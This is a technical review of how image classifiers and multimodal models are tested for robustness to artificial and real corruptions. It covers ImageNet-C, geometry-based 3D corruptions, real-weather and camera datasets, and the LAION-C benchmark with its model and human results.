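The differences between designs are also small for a study with 21 models, where a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.87. Comparisons between designs are more precise than this interval suggests, because they use the same models. The benefit of covering more categories also appeared on all five natural sets. A varied benchmark is therefore a reasonable choice, but the size of its advantage could easily change with other models.

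Three of the five natural sets contain new or difficult photographs, and two contain drawings and other renditions. None consists of photographs taken in fog or with a faulty camera. The study therefore supports using a variety of corruptions to predict robustness to changes in content and style, which is somewhat different from predicting robustness to real corruptions. It also did not include ImageNet-C-bar.

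### Realism from scene geometry

Another approach is to make each artificial corruption more like its real counterpart. ImageNet-C corrupts images without accounting for depth, but real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and when a camera moves sideways, near objects blur more than far ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* uses the geometry of the scene to reproduce such effects. Its 20 corruptions include changes in focus, lighting and viewpoint, as well as camera motion, video compression and objects that block one another. Three of them, two kinds of sensor noise and a reduction in colour levels, need no geometry.

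Fog is the simplest example. If R is the clean image, A is the light scattered by the air and d is the distance to the object at pixel x, the foggy image is

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

The value t is the share of light from the object that reaches the camera, and β sets the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.05 per metre, the camera receives 61% of the light from an object 10 metres away, but only 5% from one 60 metres away.

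To simulate motion blur, the software turns the picture into a cloud of 3D points, moves a virtual camera along a path, fills the gaps that open up behind objects, and combines the resulting views into one blurred image.

Most photographs, including those in ImageNet, don't record how far objects are from the camera, so another network has to estimate these distances. To check whether the estimates are good enough, the developers corrupted the same scenes once with true distances and once with estimated ones. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

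They also compared their focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a professional video-editing program, on 200 images. The correlation between a network's errors on the two was 0.80, clearly higher than when the flat defocus blur of ImageNet-C was compared with After Effects. This is useful evidence, but the After Effects images are also artificial. The developers used them because labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce and expensive.

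Training on flat corruptions helped only a little with geometric ones. In the developers' tests of a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces, adding flat corruptions to the training lowered error by 10% on flat corruptions but only 3% on geometric ones. Adding geometric corruptions as well lowered the error on the After Effects images from 6.50 to 4.94. On a separate set of everyday photographs without added corruptions, the error rose slightly, from 23.67 to 24.65 degrees.

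On ImageNet, models ranked in broadly the same order on the flat corruptions and the more realistic geometric ones. But adding AugMix to DeepAugment improved the score much more on the flat set, so making the corruptions more realistic changed how useful a method appeared.

### Separating the cause of a corruption from its appearance

Corruptions with different causes can look alike. A picture may be blurred because the lens was out of focus, the camera moved, or the camera's software smoothed away noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each corruption both by cause and by appearance.

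The cause is the stage at which the problem arises:

- the environment, such as fog
- the lens or sensor
- processing and compression
- transfer of the data or a fault elsewhere in the system.

The appearance is one of 11 kinds, such as noise, blur, colour changes or hidden areas. Becker and colleagues combine the two into 12 practical groups. They point out that an object detector that handles artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on similar-looking motion blur, because the two kinds of blur differ in their details and tend to occur alongside different faults.

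In this classification, none of ImageNet-C's corruptions, including the four extra ones, belongs to the groups for hidden areas or for transfer and system faults. Border and obstruction, the two corruptions that had no overlap with ImageNet-C in Laugros and colleagues' earlier work, hide parts of the picture, as checkerboard does. Checkerboard is a little less artificial than it seems, because real dirt on a lens also hides parts of a scene, though never in a checkerboard pattern.

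### Does severity 3 always mean the same thing?

Becker and colleagues also measured how strongly each severity level changes an image. Their clearest example is Gaussian blur, which has five levels in both the ImageNet-C code and a collection designed for image-quality research. The table gives PSNR, which is based on pixel error and falls as the image changes more, and LPIPS, which rises as the image changes more.

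| Severity | PSNR, ImageNet-C code | PSNR, image-quality set | LPIPS, ImageNet-C code | LPIPS, image-quality set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | no change | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

Blur at severity 3 in the image-quality set is about as strong as blur at severity 1 in the ImageNet-C code. At severity 2, the average squared pixel difference is about 14 times larger in the ImageNet-C version. A detector tested on both at the same severity level could look far more robust to the image-quality set's blur because that blur is weaker.

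Even within the ImageNet-C family, a higher severity level does not always change the image more. Elastic transformation changes the pixels more at severities 1 and 2 than at any higher level, and the saturation change is weaker at severity 3 than at severity 2. Becker and colleagues measured this on photographs from COCO, an object detection dataset, so the exact values may differ on ImageNet.

Even if all corruptions distorted images equally, some would still be harder for classifiers than others. At severity 3, brightness is one of the easiest corruptions for classifiers, although it changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does. Becker and colleagues therefore present their figures as a description of how strong the corruptions are and keep the original severity levels.

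Corruption severity can be matched by visibility or by difficulty, depending on the comparison. 3D Common Corruptions matched its corruptions to ImageNet-C's by visibility, using SSIM, a measure of how much local structure an image retains. Mintun and colleagues instead used the baseline error to match difficulty. Using the same severity numbers for two sets of corruptions does not ensure that they match in either respect.

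### Evidence from real weather and real cameras

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, trained on clear-weather street scenes. They tested the models on similar images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

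| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, although the two look different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicted it better. The brightness corruption only weakly predicted performance at night, which is less surprising because it lightens images instead of darkening them.

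Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable stand-in for real conditions. That seems too strong when a particular condition matters, such as fog. The correlations also use raw scores, so they don't separate robustness from general accuracy. Repeating the comparison with the geometric fog from 3D Common Corruptions would be useful, since it thickens with distance as real fog does.

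Making artificial weather look real doesn't show that it predicts robustness to real weather either. *CrowdCC*, the crowd-counting benchmark, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until two measurable properties of each fall within the range found in real photographs. The paper notes that this checks only appearance, not whether models would rank the same way in real weather. *Failure or Drift?*, a 2026 study of software that maps its surroundings from a moving camera, uses a more demanding standard. It compares how the methods fail and how they rank under artificial and real corruptions, without expecting the errors to be equal in size.

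To study the effects of cameras under controlled conditions, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on and off. They varied the sensor's sensitivity, the shutter speed and the aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. They found that existing digital augmentations did not cover these changes, and that adding real camera variations to the training data improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

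A photograph of a screen still differs from a photograph of an object. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a 2025 successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures and six lighting conditions so that light falls on the picture instead of coming from it.

Researchers could use these collections to test Mintun and colleagues' proposal. Every photograph has a known original, so they could place each camera setting in the transform feature space and measure its distance to each artificial corruption. They could then check whether robustness carries over better when the setting and the corruption are closer together.

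### When variety and realism conflict

A benchmark with room for only a few corruptions has to trade variety against realism. A realistic camera test might need to include defocus, motion blur and software smoothing separately, because each has its own cause and remedy. A test designed for variety would probably include only one of these, leaving room for unrelated corruptions such as changing the colours or covering part of the image.

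Testing on unfamiliar corruptions and predicting real-world performance also call for different choices of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues chose those in ImageNet-C-bar to be far from ImageNet-C, but for predicting real-world performance they recommend artificial corruptions as close as possible to the real ones. Close matches are better for a road camera with known hazards, where adding checkerboards to the average would only make the score harder to interpret. Variety is more valuable for a classifier that may end up in many products, because nobody can list the real corruptions in advance.

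The conflict is smaller if the candidate corruptions are already realistic. Becker and colleagues simulate 16 camera and system faults, such as an obstructed lens, a damaged sensor and memory errors, and report that some cause sudden failures unlike those from the usual corruptions. Researchers could run Mintun and colleagues' search on a pool of such faults, keep those furthest from ImageNet-C, and test these on real cameras where possible.

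## Which corruptions are new to models trained on web-scale data?

A corruption tests how a model handles unfamiliar images only if the model did not see that corruption in training. When ImageNet-C was designed, it was reasonable to assume this of most of its corruptions, because the networks of the time were trained on ImageNet. Many recent models are trained on images collected from the web, which include plenty of blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. Such a model may do well on ImageNet-C because it can handle new corruptions or because it saw similar ones in training.

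The web collection LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned images. Developers have used it and a larger successor, LAION-2B, to train versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts.

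Even a rare corruption could affect a model trained on a collection of this size. If one image in 10,000 had it, the model would see 40,000 examples, and Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that networks can learn from a corruption that appears in a very small share of their training images.

Li and colleagues also found that large models kept an average accuracy close to or above 60% on ImageNet-C, with little drop at higher severities. They describe the benchmark as saturating, meaning that strong models now score so similarly that it is hard to tell which is more robust.

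### How much does exposure help?

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove the familiar images from the training data and retrain the model. Two studies did this with CLIP, but they tested drawings and other changes of style rather than corruptions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, took a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and removed every image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was. When they trained CLIP on the remaining images, its accuracy fell only slightly, so close matches to the test images could not explain most of its success.

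But a sketch of a dog can help a model with sketches of cats, even if the two pictures are not very similar. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal were drawings, paintings or other renditions. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to build a set of 57 million photographs. The table gives CLIP's accuracy, in percent, on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

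| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half, but not all, of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Accuracy on renditions therefore seems to depend on both exposure to them and general ability.

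The same experiment for a corruption such as blur would require removing every blurred picture from a web collection. That is harder, because almost every photograph is slightly blurred somewhere, and there is no clear point at which blur becomes a corruption.

### The six distortions of LAION-C

Li and colleagues instead left the training data unchanged and designed distortions that they thought would be very rare on the web, accepting that these would look highly artificial. Each distortion has five levels.

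| Distortion | What it does | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Moves regions sideways and shifts the colour channels apart | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
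| Geometric shapes | Scatters squares, circles and stars over the image | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells in a 14 by 14 grid | Up to 50 brightness units | 150 to 255 units |

LAION-C takes its photographs from the ImageNet validation set. To make the test practical for people, it merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, bottle and tool, and excludes pictures that fit more than one. Each class has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears with six distortions at five levels, for a total of 131,040 images. Guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%.

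The team chose the six corruptions from a larger pool after initial tests showed that models did well on the simpler candidates. They then set the levels so that either people or a ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer, did no better than guessing at the hardest level. Mintun and colleagues, by contrast, matched the baseline error on ImageNet-C-bar to that on ImageNet-C. A model can therefore score low on LAION-C because the corruptions are unfamiliar, hard, or both.

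### How did models score?

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on LAION-C. They also tested two multimodal models, which take both images and text, on a subset of 48,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels, for some of these models and for people.

| Model | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
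| EVA, giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 |
| EVA-02, large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 |
| ViT-L, CLIP (OpenAI) | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 55.4 | 98.6 |
| ViT-H, CLIP (LAION-2B) | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP (LAION-2B) | 54.8 | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 77.4 |
| BEiT-v2, large | 47.7 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 11.8 | 70.2 |
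| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21k) | 47.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 | 42.4 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |

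Scores ranged from about 20% for the ResNet-50 to 67.5% for the largest EVA model, a far wider spread than on ImageNet-C. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell in the middle. When they failed on stickers, they often named something in one of the pasted patches instead of the picture underneath. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models.

The two benchmarks still rank models in a broadly similar order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C is therefore still largely useful for ranking models, even if the differences in score are now small.

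In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) compared methods that use unlabelled test images to adapt a model during testing. Without adaptation, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle severity. Their own method raised these scores to 60.6% and 26.3%. Tent, a well-known older method, raised the ImageNet-C score to 58.1% but lowered the LAION-C score to 0.8%. Tent trains a model to be more certain of its answers, which can backfire when most of those answers are wrong. A score of 0.8% is far below what guessing among 16 classes would give, so this study evidently used narrower classes, and its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

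### Are the distortions really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. Their search for ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION is convincing evidence that the old corruptions are familiar, but it doesn't show that the new ones are absent. Photomosaics and glitch art are established styles, and the team based its glitch effect on a public program for making glitch art. They argue only that the distortions are rare, and a rare kind of picture can still have thousands of examples in a collection of billions.

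Their second argument is that models do worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. They reason that a model that solves a test almost perfectly either generalises very well or was trained on similar images, so a much harder test is more likely to be unfamiliar. But a test can also be hard because little of the object is visible. The team estimates that the geometric shapes hide 62% of the object at the easiest level and 93% at the hardest.

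The difficulty of a corruption is weak evidence that it is new to web-trained models. The ViT-B/16 in *Back to Source* was trained on ImageNet rather than web-scale data, and it still did far worse on LAION-C. Exposure to web images can't explain that model's gap between the two benchmarks, so at least part of the gap for web-trained models probably has other causes.

Comparing medium-sized models gives better evidence about exposure. A ViT-B/32 and a ConvNeXt-B that both started from LAION-2B averaged 36.4% and 42.3%, while the ViT-B/16 from the much smaller ImageNet-21k averaged 47.1%. Models trained on LAION should have an advantage if it contained many pictures like these, so their lower scores fit the claim that the distortions are rare in LAION. But the models also differ in other ways. For example, the ViT-B/32 divides an image into patches twice as wide as those of the ViT-B/16, so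 it works with less detail.

The third argument uses the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. It runs every image through a network and summarises the features of each collection by their average μ and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

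For a single feature, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between two image sets is the squared difference between the feature's averages plus the squared difference between its standard deviations. Using features from a CLIP model, the FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This is the only one of the three arguments that measures the images themselves. It still has two weaknesses:

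- FID also depends on what the pictures show. LAION-C contains 16 kinds of object, while LAION contains almost everything. The distance from LAION to the same photographs without distortions would show how much of the 70 comes from the distortions.
- FID compares whole collections, much as MMD compares the averages of two groups of transformations. If LAION had 40,000 photomosaics among its 400 million images, they would barely move its average, but a model could learn from them.

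Searching LAION for the nearest neighbour of each distorted image, with a method like that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), would avoid the second weakness. The evidence makes it likely that these distortions are less common on the web than blur or compression, but it doesn't show how rare they are or how much of a model's error comes from their rarity.

### Do the images still contain enough information?

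To check that LAION-C is solvable, Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H from the table on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose on all of them:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
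| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. This is less certain at the hardest levels, where the model, after this training, correctly classified 90.0% of images with vertical lines but only 47.7% with mosaic and 14.3% with stickers.

For stickers and shapes, the rises in the paper's table are quite different from those in its separate results for the five levels. Averaging the five levels gives a rise from 45.4% to 61.0% on stickers and from 12.3% to 90.2% on shapes. For the other four distortions, the two sets of figures agree to within 2 points.

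The large gains are also some evidence that mosaics were unfamiliar to the model, since a model that had already learned to handle them would have gained less from training on them. The overlapping score rests on similar reasoning. For a proper comparison, the team would need to train the same model on the ImageNet-C corruptions and show that it gains less.

### People and models on the same images

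Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in the human experiment. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. They first practised on other distortions to learn the task without getting used to the ones in the test.

On mosaic, glitched images and vertical lines, the best models did about as well as the best people. On the other three corruptions, the best models did much better than the best people. For example, the highest score on geometric shapes was 81.0% for a model and 40.4% for a person. People still did better in some cases, such as the hardest level of vertical lines, where they beat every model.

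Small differences between people and models are unreliable here. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each, so the "best person" in the table is several people. A score of 58% on 300 images has a standard error of 2.8 points, which makes the human lead of 4.4 points on mosaic uncertain. The differences on stickers, shapes and luminance all exceed 17 points and are much more reliable. A time limit may also have lowered people's scores, although a few seconds is usually enough to recognise an ordinary photograph.

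Models and people failed on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here p_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. The value is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Between models and people, it ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption.

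Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can't be high when two observers differ a lot in accuracy. On geometric shapes, the average person scored 34.3% and the best model 81.0%. Even if the model correctly classified every image that the person did, they would agree on only 53.3% of the images, so κ could not exceed about 0.22. Klein and colleagues also note that the LAION-C values have no confidence intervals. When they re-examined older experiments, the general difference between people and models held up, but many differences between models did not.

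The LAION-C experiment also can't show how often two people make the same mistakes, because only one person saw each image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used an older set of distorted photographs with several human answers per image. The study grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and compared errors within each group. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. Models that learn from both images and text came closest most consistently.

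Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some of the hidden objects from the background. A patch of water between the stickers, for example, makes a boat or a fish more likely. Relying on the background helps on the benchmark, but it could mislead a model when an object appears somewhere unusual.

### Newer multimodal models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open multimodal models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on questions about images altered in 49 ways. The models usually performed well even under severe noise and compression. Artefacts from enlarging an image and distortions of its shape did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points.

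Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the images. Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% correctly with the images and 40.0% without them. The most damaging change lowered its accuracy by 33.9 points, or 70% of what the images had added.

How often a corruption appears in web data explains some of these results. Noise and compression are common on the web, while upside-down pictures are rare, and turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded changes at their highest severity. But enlarged images are also common on the web, and they caused some of the worst failures. Saxena and colleagues think the models are sensitive to changes in spatial detail, perhaps because they process an image in patches.

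The study also shows that some ImageNet-C corruptions are harder than others. Elastic transformation and zoom blur were among the three most damaging changes at high severity. Glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average even at low severity, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. An average over all corruptions can therefore look saturated while a few remain difficult.

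Recognising an object in a distorted image is a different skill from identifying the distortion. *DistortBench* (Goyal et al., 2026) tested whether 18 multimodal models could identify the type and severity of a distortion from four choices. The best model was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for a majority vote among several people.

### Do models only memorise corruptions?

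The best models on LAION-C can handle distortions that are rare or absent in their training data. One of them classified 98.6% of the luminance checkerboards correctly, compared with 53.1% for the average person. It seems unlikely that the web contains enough such pictures to explain this, so memorisation alone is a poor account of how these models work.

However, a distortion can be missing from the training images and still resemble something in the training method. EVA and BEiT models are trained partly by masked image modelling, in which they fill in hidden patches of an image. This prepares them for stickers, which also hide patches of the image. Among the 16 vision models with detailed results, the four trained this way scored highest on stickers, from 34.6% to 53.4%. None of the other 12 exceeded 24.6%.

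The benefit may be narrow, since the large BEiT model scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, which also hide the object. Its training hides squares 16 pixels wide, the same size as the stickers. The difference in scores fits Mintun and colleagues' similarity account, but it needs checking because the paper's figures are inconsistent on these two distortions.

A web-trained model's ImageNet-C score still helps predict how well it will handle blur or compression, even if it does well because it saw those corruptions in training. The score is much weaker evidence about corruptions that are rare on the web. LAION-C is a better test for those, as long as developers don't train on it, as its creators have asked.
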